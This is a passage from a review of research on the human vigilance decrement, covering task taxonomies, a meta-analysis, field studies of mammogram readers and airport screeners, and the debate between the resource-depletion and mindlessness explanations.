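The simultaneous task had also differed in requiring people to pick the signal out of noise, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. When both lights dimmed slightly, people had to remember the normal brightness, and sensitivity fell. It did not fall when only one light dimmed, or when a small circle appeared in one of them, since people could see the difference directly.

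These experiments supported a taxonomy that Parasuraman and Davies had published in 1977. It sorts tasks by the sense used, the number of sources to watch, the type of judgement and the event rate, which counts as fast at 24 or more events a minute. In the studies they reviewed, sensitivity declined only in fast successive tasks, and not in all of those. The sense used and the number of sources did not affect whether it declined. The taxonomy therefore predicts a loss of sensitivity, but not the rise in the criterion, which occurs in every category.

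Davies and Parasuraman's explanation was that remembering a standard takes mental capacity, which leaves less for coping with a fast stream of events. Consistent with this, the National Academies chapter lists experiments in which faster events, irregular events and uncertain locations all harmed performance more in successive tasks.

Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that judgements in successive tasks merely take longer. They analysed data from 57 students who judged pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, at 30 pairs a minute. One group looked for any pair that differed in letter or colour, while the successive group looked for a red p with a blue d, a combination they had to remember. Detection declined equally in both groups. When the researchers counted responses slower than 1.5 seconds as misses, as many studies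 do, the successive group did worse overall but still did not decline faster. On a real watch with a deadline, a judgement that comes too late has the same effect as a missed signal.

Two features of the experiment weaken it as a test of the taxonomy. The letters were so far apart that people had to remember one while looking at the other, so even the simultaneous task needed some memory. Everyone had also practised with signals on one trial in four, whereas in the session itself signals came on only one in 30. On Craig's account, that drop alone would make both groups more reluctant to report signals.

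### The 1995 meta-analysis

Judi See and colleagues tested the taxonomy on a larger scale in 1995. They gathered 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 conditions in total, and calculated how much sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each condition. The average effect was 0.73, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many that were neither fast nor successive. They concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more common than researchers had believed.

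See and colleagues divided the fall in sensitivity by a measure of random variation over time, so an effect of 0.73 does not mean that people missed 73 percent more signals. That measure leaves out stable differences between people, which can make an effect look large. A few very large effects, including one of about 5, also pulled up the average, and the median was only 0.55. Rare false alarms may also have inflated many of the measured losses.

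See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, in which signals differ physically from other events, from cognitive tasks, in which people judge numbers, letters or other symbols. They found a three-way interaction: the effect of event rate depended on both the type of comparison and whether the task was sensory or cognitive. As the event rate rose from 5 to 60 a minute, the predicted loss of sensitivity grew from almost nothing to about 1.0 in successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. In simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks, a higher event rate slightly reduced the predicted loss.

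It is hard to see why having to remember a standard should make speed harmful when people judge brightness but harmless when they judge digits. The pattern comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, not from one experiment that varied all three features. The taxonomy also predicts the largest losses in fast, successive, sensory tasks, but the preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found no loss of sensitivity with that combination. The taxonomy is still useful for identifying demanding watches, but it is weak evidence that a particular watcher is losing sensitivity.

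### Judging numbers and symbols

Results from cognitive tasks conflict even on whether detection falls. In a 1984 experiment by Warm and colleagues, people watched pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the signal was a pair whose digits differed by no more than one, but gradually rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Loeb and colleagues could not reproduce that rise in 1987, and See's meta-analysis suggested that it occurs only under very select conditions.

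Gyles and colleagues offer two reasons for the confusion. First, many of these tasks involve no real uncertainty. Two clearly printed digits either differ by one or they don't, so most errors are probably guesses or slips, which d′ does not describe well. Second, some supposedly cognitive tasks were partly tests of eyesight. In one experiment, people looked for lowercase letters among capitals, and the decline was worse when other letters crowded the targets or when the targets appeared at the edge of vision.

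Their cybersecurity task avoided both problems because the numbers were easy to read but the correct answer was uncertain. The task was fast and required people to compare each set of numbers with a remembered standard, yet hits barely fell. This is good evidence that a fast stream of symbols need not cause a noticeable decline within 12 minutes. It is weaker evidence about real security work, where shifts last hours and far fewer than one event in five is an attack.

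### Strength and duration of the signal

Stronger signals raise the detection rate and make it more stable over time. In a 1977 experiment by Corcoran and colleagues, people listened to a series of sound pulses that suddenly became louder halfway through the session. Detection improved and stayed higher until the end. Faint or blurred signals have the opposite effect. When Nuechterlein and colleagues asked people to spot a particular digit in a rapid series of blurred ones, performance fell within five minutes.

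Signals that last longer are also easier to catch, because someone whose attention has wandered has more time to notice them. The benefit shrinks with each added second and stops at about four seconds.

A better display can compensate for a shorter signal, but it may not prevent the decline in detection. In Jane Mackworth's clock experiment, one group watched for quarter-second pauses of the hand on a plain black face. For another, the pauses lasted only 0.17 seconds, but the face had two white marks that made movement easier to judge. The first group's detection rate fell from 72 percent in the first ten minutes to 59 percent in the last ten, and the second group's fell from 76 to 58 percent. Each group had only about seven people.

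### Uncertainty about time and place

People detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals come at regular intervals. In experiments by Alluisi and colleagues, response times rose linearly with uncertainty about when signals would come. Few real monitoring jobs can use this, because someone who knew when the next signal was due would have little need to watch for it.

Uncertainty about where a signal will appear is easier to reduce. When signals can appear in several parts of a display, people detect fewer of them overall and watch the likeliest places more closely. This is sensible on average, but it leaves the unlikely places poorly watched. A guard who has only seen intruders at the front gate will probably be slow to notice one at the back.

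### Hearing, sight and touch

People are generally better at listening for signals than at watching or feeling for them, and their performance declines less. Much of the advantage over sight seems to come from people being able to hear a sound even when they look away from the screen. When experimenters made the display impossible to avoid seeing, visual detection rose to match auditory detection. Presenting the same signal to both sight and hearing works better than using either alone.

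People's scores on listening for signals often correlate weakly with their scores on watching for them, though the correlation is stronger when both tasks require the same type of judgement. A supervisor should therefore test people on the kind of signal they will monitor.

### Number of displays

Experiments on how the number of displays affects the decline have had mixed results. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but people missed a fair number of signals throughout, so their steady performance did not mean they were monitoring well.

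The number of objects on a single display can also affect the decline. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, people monitored a simulated air traffic radar. Detection times lengthened steadily with 16 aircraft on the screen but not at two lower densities. The increase came mainly from a growing number of very slow responses, which looks more like occasional lapses than a general slowing.

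Practice may explain some of the disagreement. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise the signals almost automatically. Their detection then held steady throughout the watch, and declined only in tasks that still required deliberate effort. A supervisor therefore cannot predict the decline well from the number of screens without also knowing how practised the watchers are.

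### Two jobs compared

A paint inspector at a car factory and an operator who monitors two pressure gauges have jobs that differ on most of these features:

| Feature | Paint inspector | Gauge operator |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 40 panels a minute | 2 pairs of readings a minute |
| Signal probability | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Judgement | Is this panel slightly darker than the remembered standard? | Do the two gauges in view agree? |
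| Duration of signal | 1.5 seconds | Until someone acknowledges it |
| Place | Anywhere on the panel | Always the same two gauges |

The inspector's hit rate should fall further during a watch. Speed is the strongest reason, because faster streams have lowered detection in many experiments, including those that kept signal probability equal across speeds. The short viewing time and uncertain signal location should also make it harder to recover from a moment's inattention. The need to judge items against a remembered standard supports the prediction less strongly, because the evidence on successive tasks conflicts so much.

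The size of the difference is much harder to predict. No formula converts these features into a hit rate. The inspector's losses may come mostly from reluctance to report and from lapses, even though the job falls in the taxonomy's category where sensitivity is most likely to decline. Both workers will probably be cautious about reporting, since signals are equally rare in the two jobs.

The prediction for the operator is less certain still. The operator sees a signal roughly every 100 minutes, compared with about 12 an hour for the inspector. A two-hour experiment at the operator's rate would give each person only one or two signals, too few to show a decline, so the expectation that the operator will hold steady comes from watches with far more frequent signals. Because the mismatch stays on the gauges, a lapse would show up as a late response instead of a miss. The supervisor should therefore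 record how long the operator takes to report each mismatch.

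## Checking whether laboratory results hold for a real job

Most of the evidence behind these predictions comes from laboratory participants rather than people at work. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) describes a fairly typical modern experiment. In its first part, 63 psychology students earned extra credit by watching for signals while steering a simulated car for about 12 minutes. Missing a signal harmed no one. A supervisor may reasonably doubt that such results apply to a radiologist or an airport screener.

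### The case against the laboratory

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, takes this doubt furthest. He calls the decrement "iatrogenic", a medical term for an illness caused by treatment, because he thinks the way psychologists study the decline produces it. In an experiment, the experimenter decides what matters and orders the watcher to keep looking for it. Hancock argues that people sensibly adapt how they watch to a bad situation, and the experimenter then records this as a failure. He wants designers to fix the displays and the jobs instead of blaming the operator.

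The full objection includes several claims about how laboratory watches differ from real ones, the first being that the experimenter imposes the task. But employers impose tasks too, and a baggage screener has no more say over what counts as a signal than a student in an experiment. Hancock's remedy is to design work so that nobody has to monitor in this way, which makes sense only if some jobs require such monitoring. His argument may explain why people's performance declines, but it gives no reason to expect a smaller decline in a job that resembles the experiment.

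The decrement has also been reported among wartime radar operators, who had far more at stake than students in a laboratory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1944 Royal Air Force report that performance dropped at 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and at 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. However, the report is weak evidence because it gives few details of its methods and omits the number of operators.

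Critics also point out that laboratory signals are far too common. The classic curves come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, while a breast-screening reader in England comes across roughly one cancer every two hours. Laboratory results may therefore understate the problem, since Baddeley and Colquhoun found that the criterion rose most when signals were rarest. But they may also overstate it, because part of the decline may come from students learning how rare the signals are, which an experienced worker already knows.

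Finally, a computer usually sets the pace in the laboratory, and the signal disappears within a second or so. Only some jobs work this way, so whether the objection applies depends on the job.

Few researchers have measured the decline in real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a database of medical research, but only four in real workplaces. They missed at least one airport study, but workplace studies are still a very small share of the total.

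### Breast screening

The largest body of field evidence comes from English breast screening, where two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms in batches of about 35 women. If both readers go through a batch in the same order and their attention fades, both will be at their worst for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader should then help, because that reader would start with the women the other sees last.

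Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a randomised trial with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women to compare readers working in the same order with readers working in opposite orders. The order made no difference. Screening detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order. The readers also disagreed about equally often, and the centres recalled about the same share of women for further tests.

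Between the first and 40th cases in a batch, individual readers' chance of finding a cancer stayed the same, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent. Some of that fall came from differences between the women, since it was smaller after the researchers adjusted for age and previous screening.

Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could have missed a slower decline, and nobody yet knew how many cancers the readers had overlooked. The 2024 analysis of the same trial addressed both gaps. Readers often work through several batches in a row, so the researchers treated these as one session unless the reader had recorded no decision for 20 minutes. This let them follow readers for up to 200 cases. They counted 2,046 cancers found through symptoms in the three years after screening, as well as the 8,761 found by screening.

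As readers worked through 200 cases, their recall rate fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. Sensitivity (d′) held steady while the criterion rose, and the recall rate rose partway back after a break.

So the readers did become stricter, which is the most common change in laboratory watchers. By the end of a long session they recalled about 14 fewer women in every thousand. Readers recall many women on slight suspicion, and only about one in five of the women recalled in the trial had cancer. As readers become stricter, they drop the most doubtful cases first, so few of those 14 women are likely to have had cancer.

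The analysis does not rule out a small loss, though. The researchers estimated that every five additional cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (95 percent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 4 percent, with a range from an 11 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found a 5 percent fall over the first 100 cases, along with a 19 percent fall in false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast this with their own result, but the Norwegian figure is well within the English margin of error. Both studies are consistent with a loss of a few percent over 100 cases, which is less than Mackworth's watchers lost in half an hour, even though 100 cases take nearly two hours to read at the average English speed.

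The English readers also chose when to stop, so anyone who felt their attention slipping could take a break. The data therefore don't show how well those readers would have done if they had kept going. The results are a good reason to let readers work long sessions if they want to, but they offer little support for requiring it.

Performance that holds steady within a session can still decline over a whole shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists who worked more than 10 hours at a stretch. The share of reports with major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1 percent to 2 percent in the last two hours.

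### Airport screening

Airport screeners do get worse over time, mainly when they work fast. Many airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so supervisors can measure screeners' hit rate on the job. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2016 study in which Meuter and Lacherez used such data to examine sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate was stable when images came slowly, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so misses roughly doubled.

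Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month experiment at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners either to keep their usual 20-minute sessions or to screen for up to an hour. Among the 22 screeners with long sessions, the hit rate fell at high workloads but not at low or average ones. As a session went on, screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, much as the mammogram readers recalled fewer women.

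These screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the experiment provides less evidence about a full hour than its design suggests. It also measured workload as images screened per minute, so a screener who hurried by choice would count as having a high workload. This makes it hard to tell whether pressure from the queue caused the misses.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) had far more data, with 1,482 screeners and 642,035 test images over two years. The hit rate fell even within sessions of 25 minutes or less, and fell faster at high workloads. But the effect was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in time on task reduced the odds of a hit by about 2.5 percent, which would lower a 90 percent hit rate to 89.8 percent. Working in a quiet room instead of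 at the checkpoint made about four times as much difference, and differences between screeners were larger still. The airport's system did not provide false-alarm rates, so the cause of the fall is unknown.

Airport data are also partly artificial, because screeners in Buser's long sessions saw a test image about every six minutes, far more often than anyone sees a real bomb. The system also told them whether they had caught or missed each one, and Mackworth found that this kind of feedback prevented the decline. Someone doing a similar job without test images might well get worse faster.

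### Radar and camera surveillance

A simulation by the US Federal Aviation Administration was partway between a laboratory task and the real job. In *A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women*, Thackray, Touchstone and Bailey (1978) asked 52 volunteers with no air traffic training to monitor 16 aircraft on a realistic radar display for two hours. Ten times every half hour, an aircraft's altitude reading changed to a particular warning number, which stayed on the screen for up to a minute.

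The volunteers missed only three of the 2,080 signals and raised no false alarms, so their accuracy showed no decline, but they took longer and longer to respond. Even their fastest responses slowed, and the gap between their fastest and slowest widened. If the signals had disappeared after a few seconds, some of the late responses would have been misses. How reliable a watcher looks could therefore depend on how long the system leaves a signal on the screen.

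Evidence from working operators is limited. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise one study in which researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline in vigilance among 16 radar operators, but a study that small could easily miss a modest decline. They also cite a 2015 study of camera surveillance by Donald, Donald and Thatcher, in which experienced operators were less prone to the decline. Those operators were reviewing a test film, so the study is better evidence about the effect of experience than about performance on a real shift.

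### What may protect a watcher

Expertise alone does not prevent detection from declining over time. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six experiments in which qualified readers worked through test sets of medical images. The share of abnormal cases they detected fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans. It did not fall significantly over test sets of 27 or 50 mammograms.

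The CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not spend longer on anything doubtful. That may explain the exceptionally large loss, although the experiment had no comparison group that controlled the scrolling. In breast screening, the image stays until the reader decides, so a reader whose mind has wandered can look again. The airport results also suggest that pace matters, since hits fell most when screeners viewed many images a minute.

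Short pauses probably help too. In Jenkins's 1958 clock experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Mammogram readers can take such pauses whenever they like, and the 2024 analysis counted them as working continuously through any pause shorter than 20 minutes. The researchers got similar results with a 10-minute limit, but readers could still have taken many shorter pauses.

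The effect of stakes is harder to assess. Readers presumably want to find cancers more than students want to find double jumps, and they know that someone could die if they miss one. But the wartime operators also had strong motives. None of the field studies varied stakes, pace and pauses separately, so any ranking of their importance is partly a guess, though control over the pace seems most likely to be the main factor.

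### Questions to ask about a post

Test signals from the first and last parts of an actual watch are a better guide to performance on that job than any laboratory study. Without test signals, a supervisor can ask the following questions. The more often the answer is no, the more seriously they should take the laboratory figures.

- Can the watcher take longer over a doubtful event? A mammogram reader can, but a lifeguard cannot slow down the swimmers.
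- Does the signal stay until someone responds? If so, check how much delay the job can tolerate.
- Can the watcher look away for half a minute without missing anything?
- Does the watcher already report many doubtful cases? If so, a stricter criterion will mostly remove false alarms. A watcher who reports only clear cases has less to spare.
- Does the watcher soon find out about misses?
- Has the watcher done the job long enough to know how rare the signals are?

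## Finding the cause: exhausted resources or mindless responding

Test signals can show a supervisor that detection falls during a watch, but the remedy depends on the cause. If monitoring uses up the watcher's mental capacity, the watcher needs rest or an easier task, such as one with clearer signals or a slower stream of events. If monotony makes the watcher stop paying attention, the watcher needs a more engaging task. The wrong remedy could make matters worse, since a slower production line would add to a paint inspector's boredom and an extra duty would further tire an inspector who was already exhausted.

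Psychologists have argued about the cause of the vigilance decrement since Mackworth's experiments. Helton and Russell (2015), who favour the exhaustion explanation, write in *Rest is best* that most vigilance researchers do too.

### The resource depletion account

The resource depletion account assumes that people can process only a limited amount of information at a time, and that this capacity recovers more slowly than a vigilance task uses it up. In this account, the task draws on capacity continuously because any event could be the signal, so the watcher has to judge every one. As the watch goes on, less capacity is left for each judgement, and the watcher misses more signals or takes longer to respond.

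Suppose judging one event uses 3 units of capacity and the watcher recovers 60 units a minute. At 10 events a minute, the watcher uses 30 units and keeps up. At 30 events a minute, the watcher uses 90 units and falls 30 units further behind every minute.

If exhausted resources cause the decrement, detection should fall faster when signals are fainter, when events come more often or when the watcher has to remember something, because each of these uses more capacity. A second task should also make the decline steeper. People should find monitoring tiring and recover when they rest.

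Helton and Russell use "resources" to mean specific mental processes, which they link closely to working memory, the short-term store in which people hold information while using it. They reject some critics' reading of the resource account as a theory of willpower. The psychologist Christopher Wickens divided capacity into several separate pools. On that view, someone looking for a spot on a screen does worse when also remembering positions than when also remembering words.

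### The mindlessness account

The mindlessness account grew out of research on everyday slips. *Oops!* (Robertson, Manly and colleagues, 1997) gives the examples of pouring cream into a coffee that someone wanted black and throwing away the vegetables while keeping the peelings. In such cases, the person carries on with a familiar routine after they have stopped paying attention to it.

The same kind of slip is easy to make on a watch. The events look alike, they come at a steady pace and the right answer is nearly always the same. Nothing on the display holds the watcher's attention, so keeping it there takes effort. When that effort fails, the watcher responds out of routine and treats the next event as ordinary even if it is a signal. The watcher still has the capacity to detect the signal but is not applying it to the task.

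On this account, the decline should be worst in the dullest tasks, and variety or extra work should reduce it. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) drew a further prediction from the same account, that people who have withdrawn their attention should report little effort and think little about how well they are doing.

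### The Sustained Attention to Response Task

Robertson and colleagues thought that ordinary vigilance tests were too easy to reveal small lapses, so they reversed the usual rule. In their Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), people see 225 digits in 4.3 minutes and press a key for every digit except 3, which comes up 25 times. Pressing soon becomes automatic, so someone whose attention has drifted will press for the 3 as well.

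People sped up before they mistakenly pressed for a 3. Among participants without brain injuries, the four presses before a mistake averaged 328 milliseconds, compared with 377 before a 3 they correctly let pass. They slowed down again after a mistake. The researchers interpreted the faster presses as a drift into automatic responding.

People who made more errors also tended to have more slips in daily life, as reported by themselves and by people who knew them, but the correlations were weak, at just under 0.3. Manly, Robertson and colleagues investigated the test further in *The absent mind* (1999), and Grier and colleagues cite both papers as finding that absent-minded people do worse on it. They add that in an ordinary vigilance task, run by Grubb and colleagues in 1994, absent-minded people did just as well as others but found the task more demanding. This looks more like extra effort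 than mindlessness.

The main objection to the SART is that its errors may come from hurrying. A faster press leaves less time to recognise the digit and hold back the finger, so someone who chooses to go quickly will press for more 3s even while paying close attention. Hurrying explains the speeding-up before errors as well as drifting attention does. Robertson and colleagues conceded that response times alone could not show which explanation was right.

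They had better evidence against a related objection, that the SART measures only how well people can suppress a response. In 34 patients with brain injuries, scores on tests that require this suppression explained 2 percent or less of the variation in SART errors. Adding two other tests of sustained attention raised this to about 30 percent.

The dispute about hurrying was still open when Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and Esterman (2017) reviewed it in *Recent theoretical, neural, and clinical advances in sustained attention research*. They take some reassurance from the link between SART scores and attention problems in daily life. But this link doesn't rule out the objection, because people who habitually hurry might also make everyday mistakes, such as putting cream in the wrong coffee.

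The original SART study also provides little evidence about the vigilance decrement. It is evidence that people lapse, but neither errors nor response times changed reliably during the test. With only 25 chances to make an error, a decline would have been hard to detect. Robertson and colleagues thought brief fluctuations, perhaps only seconds long, explained their results better than a steady decline.

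### Comparing the two formats

In a longer test, Grier and colleagues asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, the students saw a part, shown as a large dot between two smaller ones. The signal was a damaged part, in which one small dot was further from the centre than the other. One part in 20 was damaged. Half of the students pressed a key for damaged parts, as in an ordinary vigilance task. The other half pressed it for good parts and did nothing for damaged ones, as in the SART.

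Both groups rated their workload as high, with almost identical averages. If routine pressing caused mindlessness, the SART format should have lowered effort. Both groups also became more worried about how well they were doing, with their scores rising from 0.20 standard deviations below the average for a large British sample before the task to 0.56 above it afterwards.

Hits fell in both groups, but less in the SART format, which is the opposite of what one would expect if that format made people more mindless. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because not pressing counted as detecting a damaged part in the SART format, so someone who never pressed would have scored 100 percent on hits. Students in this group failed to press for 15.8 percent of the good parts, whereas the other group wrongly rejected only 3.0 percent. If the SART students also failed to press for some damaged parts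 without having judged them, they got credit for detecting damage they never noticed.

The ratings are better evidence, and they count heavily against the idea that people stop caring or trying. They are less useful for explaining particular misses because the students rated their workload only once, at the end. A student could have struggled to concentrate for 45 minutes, drifted for five, missed signals only in those five, and still reported a high workload.

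In *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance*, Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2005) built subtle patterns into the timing of the signals to see what people learn during a watch. People in both formats learned to expect signals at certain times, which improved performance in the ordinary format but harmed it in the SART format. A watcher in a complete daze would presumably not have learned the patterns. But people can pick up a rhythm without trying, so the result shows that they took in the signals but doesn't show how much effort they were making.

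### Removing the repetition

If the sameness of the display causes the decline, pictures that never repeat should reduce it. Head and Helton tested this in *Natural scene stimuli and lapses of sustained attention* (2012) by giving 28 people an ordinary vigilance task that used photographs of forests and cities. Detection still declined, and the participants found the task demanding and stayed engaged.

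So performance can decline even when no images are repeated. But a stream of new photographs can be monotonous if the viewer has to answer the same question about each one. The result also doesn't show how much steeper the decline would have been with repeated pictures.

Another 25 people did a SART with the same photographs and performed significantly worse than brain-injured patients had with digits in earlier studies. A likely reason is that a photograph takes longer to recognise than a digit, so people who press at a steady pace more often commit to a press too early. It is hard to believe that these volunteers were more absent-minded than the patients. If slower recognition is the reason, the result strengthens the objection that SART errors come largely from speed.

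### Making the signal harder to see

Changing the strength of the signal should help distinguish the two accounts, because a faint signal takes more work to detect. In *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, Helton and Warm (2008) assigned 176 people to watch for either an easily visible signal or a less visible one. Visibility affected both people's overall performance and how fast it declined.

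The resource depletion account predicts a steeper decline with faint signals, but fading attention could produce it too. A bright signal can catch the eye of someone who is only half watching, so people would start to miss the faint signals first as they paid less attention.

Participants' reports of their thoughts provide a better test. After the task, Helton and Warm asked participants how often they had thought about other things. Those who reported more of these thoughts did worse overall, but their detection did not fall any faster. Those who felt less energetic also did worse, and their detection declined at a different rate. These results suggest that a wandering mind lowers performance without causing the decrement. However, participants reported their thoughts only once, after the task, so their answers can't show whether their minds wandered more towards the end.

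### Adding something to remember

Experiments on working memory have given mixed results. Caggiano and Parasuraman (2004), as summarised by Helton and Russell, had people watch for a visual signal while remembering either positions or verbal material. Detection declined significantly with positions but not with verbal material. This fits the idea of separate pools of capacity, since remembering positions and watching for a visual signal would draw on the same pool.

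In Helton and Russell's earlier experiments, both kinds of memory task made the decline worse, but remembering positions interfered more with a visual watch. This suggests that all these tasks share some capacity and that similar tasks share more. Hemmerich and colleagues cite other work in which a memory load had no effect on the decline, even when it was the same type as the watch.

*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) also found no extra decline. Thirty adults judged pairs of lines. In one version they compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both with a length they had to remember. The researchers had used pilot tests to match the visual difficulty of the two versions.

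Accuracy fell from 91 to 89 percent after the first quarter of the trials, and having to remember a length made no significant difference. False alarms were slightly less common when people had to remember one, at 2.8 percent instead of 3.2, although the researchers had expected more. They suggest that keeping a length in mind may help people stay prepared for the next pair. If so, a small memory load would use some capacity but also hold the watcher's attention.

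Memory load is therefore a poor guide to how fast a watcher's performance will decline. Its effect may depend on how much people have to remember and whether remembering it helps them do the task. The length in Curley's experiment was part of the judgement, while Caggiano and Parasuraman's memory tasks competed with the monitoring task.

### When the easier task declines more

Some experiments contradict the prediction that harder tasks wear people out faster. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, describe one by Desmond and colleagues in which people watched pairs of digits. In one version, they looked for pairs in which one digit was slightly smaller than the other. In the second version, they had to remember the size of the previous pair and notice when the new one was smaller. Performance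 fell more steeply in the version that needed no memory. Warm's hard-to-reproduce experiment with pairs of digits had suggested the same pattern.

Comparisons like these usually change several things at once. In *Cognitive load mitigates the executive but not the arousal vigilance decrement*, Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues (2022) avoided this by showing everyone the same display for 33 minutes and changing only the instructions. They used the ANTI-Vea, in which an arrow is sometimes out of line and a running timer sometimes appears. Some people only had to report the misplaced arrow, while others also had to stop the timer as fast as they could.

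People with only the arrow to watch detected about 89 percent of the signals, and their hit rate fell during the session. Those with both duties detected 93.5 percent and showed no decline. Mental fatigue rose by 2.4 points on a nine-point scale among people with one duty, compared with 1.5 points among those with two. If monitoring simply drains capacity, people with two duties should have declined more.

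More work is not always better. In an earlier study, 40 people also did a third task, reporting which way the arrow pointed whenever it was in line. They detected only 82 percent of the signals, and their detection fell about as fast as it did for people who only watched the arrow. A moderate amount of work may be best, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that later research has not always reproduced the pattern.

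The benefit of the second duty may also have a simpler explanation. People used the same key for the misplaced arrow and the timer, so those with both duties had reason to press it on 40 percent of trials instead of 20. Frequent pressing may have kept them from becoming reluctant to report, just as frequent signals do. The second duty also did not help with lapses in the timer task, which became more common whether people had one duty or two.

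Grier and colleagues argued that if mindlessness caused the decline, managers could do little except fully automate the task or resort to punishment. Luna's experiment suggests that they could also assign a modest second duty, though a supervisor should measure its effect on response speed as well as on hits.

### Rest or a change of task

A break can help under both accounts, but for different reasons. On the resource depletion account, people recover because they stop using the capacity the watch needs. A different task should therefore help less than rest, and least when it resembles the watch.

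Helton and Russell tested this with 266 students, who watched for ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of the screen than usual. The students watched for just under two minutes, then watched again after a middle period of about the same length. In the middle period, some rested while a message showed how much time was left, others looked for the letter O among Ds and backward Ds, and the rest kept watching the ovals.

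| During the interruption | Sensitivity (A′) before and after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 to 0.931 | 18 milliseconds |
| Letter task | 0.910 to 0.886 | 33 milliseconds |
| No change | 0.908 to 0.883 | 70 milliseconds |

Rest was clearly best. Switching to letters limited the slowing but did not improve A′. In a second experiment with 521 students, which added two memory tasks as interruptions, rest was again best and continuing the task was worst.

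These results fit the resource depletion account, but they don't exclude boredom. The letter task was another monotonous watch, so a bored student had little reason to find it refreshing. Helton and Russell reply that a rest with a countdown is not obviously less monotonous than another task. But resting people can at least think about whatever they like. A′ could also have fallen merely because people became more reluctant to report targets.

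### What remains unexplained

The most serious weakness of the resource depletion account is that researchers rarely measure the resource separately from performance. They infer from a fall in detection that people have run low on capacity, then use the low capacity to explain the fall. Nobody can check the units in the example of 60 recovered and 90 used. The account can also explain almost any result. If a second task makes the decline worse, researchers can say that the two tasks share a pool of capacity, and if it doesn't, that they use different pools. Helton and Russell partly accept this criticism. They say that resource theorists may have been unclear about which resources they mean and may not have tested the theory strictly enough.

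A physical measure of the resource would help, and one candidate is glycogen, a store of sugar in the cells that support neurons. Guidetti and colleagues use it to connect the psychological idea of a resource with the brain's energy supply. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite reports that low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention. Glycogen might have made up the shortage, but they think showing that either fuel plays a causal role would take much more research. Blood flow in the brain also falls during some watches, which hints at exhausted resources but doesn't show that the brain has run short of anything.

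Watchers' reports of strain are harder to explain with the mindlessness account. Its supporters can answer that repeatedly returning attention to a dull display takes effort, and Guidetti and colleagues describe a version of this reply. The reply is plausible and fits Robertson's idea that people must sustain their own attention. But supporters who accept it must give up the prediction that mindless watchers should find the task easy. Both accounts then predict effort, so researchers can no longer use workload ratings to choose between them.

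The two accounts also don't easily explain the most common change during a watch, a rising criterion. Gyles and colleagues point out that if people have less and less capacity to give to the watch, their sensitivity should fall. In most recent experiments it did not. Mindlessness could explain why lapses increase, and perhaps exhaustion could too, but neither obviously explains why someone who is still paying attention should demand more evidence before reporting a signal. A better explanation is that people learn how rare the signals are, which can happen without exhaustion or boredom.

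The experiments rule out the extreme form of each account. Watchers learn the timing of signals and worry about missing them, so they are not mindless throughout a session. If every task drained a single resource at a rate set by its difficulty, extra work would always speed up the decline, but it does not. Milder versions of both accounts remain possible. People may try hard for most of a watch and still lose focus for a few seconds at a time, and a fast display with faint signals may exhaust them in a way that a slow one does not.

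A supervisor can't choose a remedy only by asking whether watchers look tired or bored. In Luna's experiment, the people with the least to do reported the greatest rise in fatigue, so a complaint of tiredness may be a reason to add a small duty instead of removing one. It is safer to try a short rest on some watches and a small extra duty on others, then compare how many test signals people catch near the end of each watch.

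## Finding the cause: attention moved elsewhere

Several accounts of the vigilance decrement are based on the assumption that mental capacity stays constant during a watch and that people gradually give less of it to the display. On this view, a watcher who misses a signal after 20 minutes may have as much capacity as at the start, but be using part of it to plan dinner.

### Why attention might move

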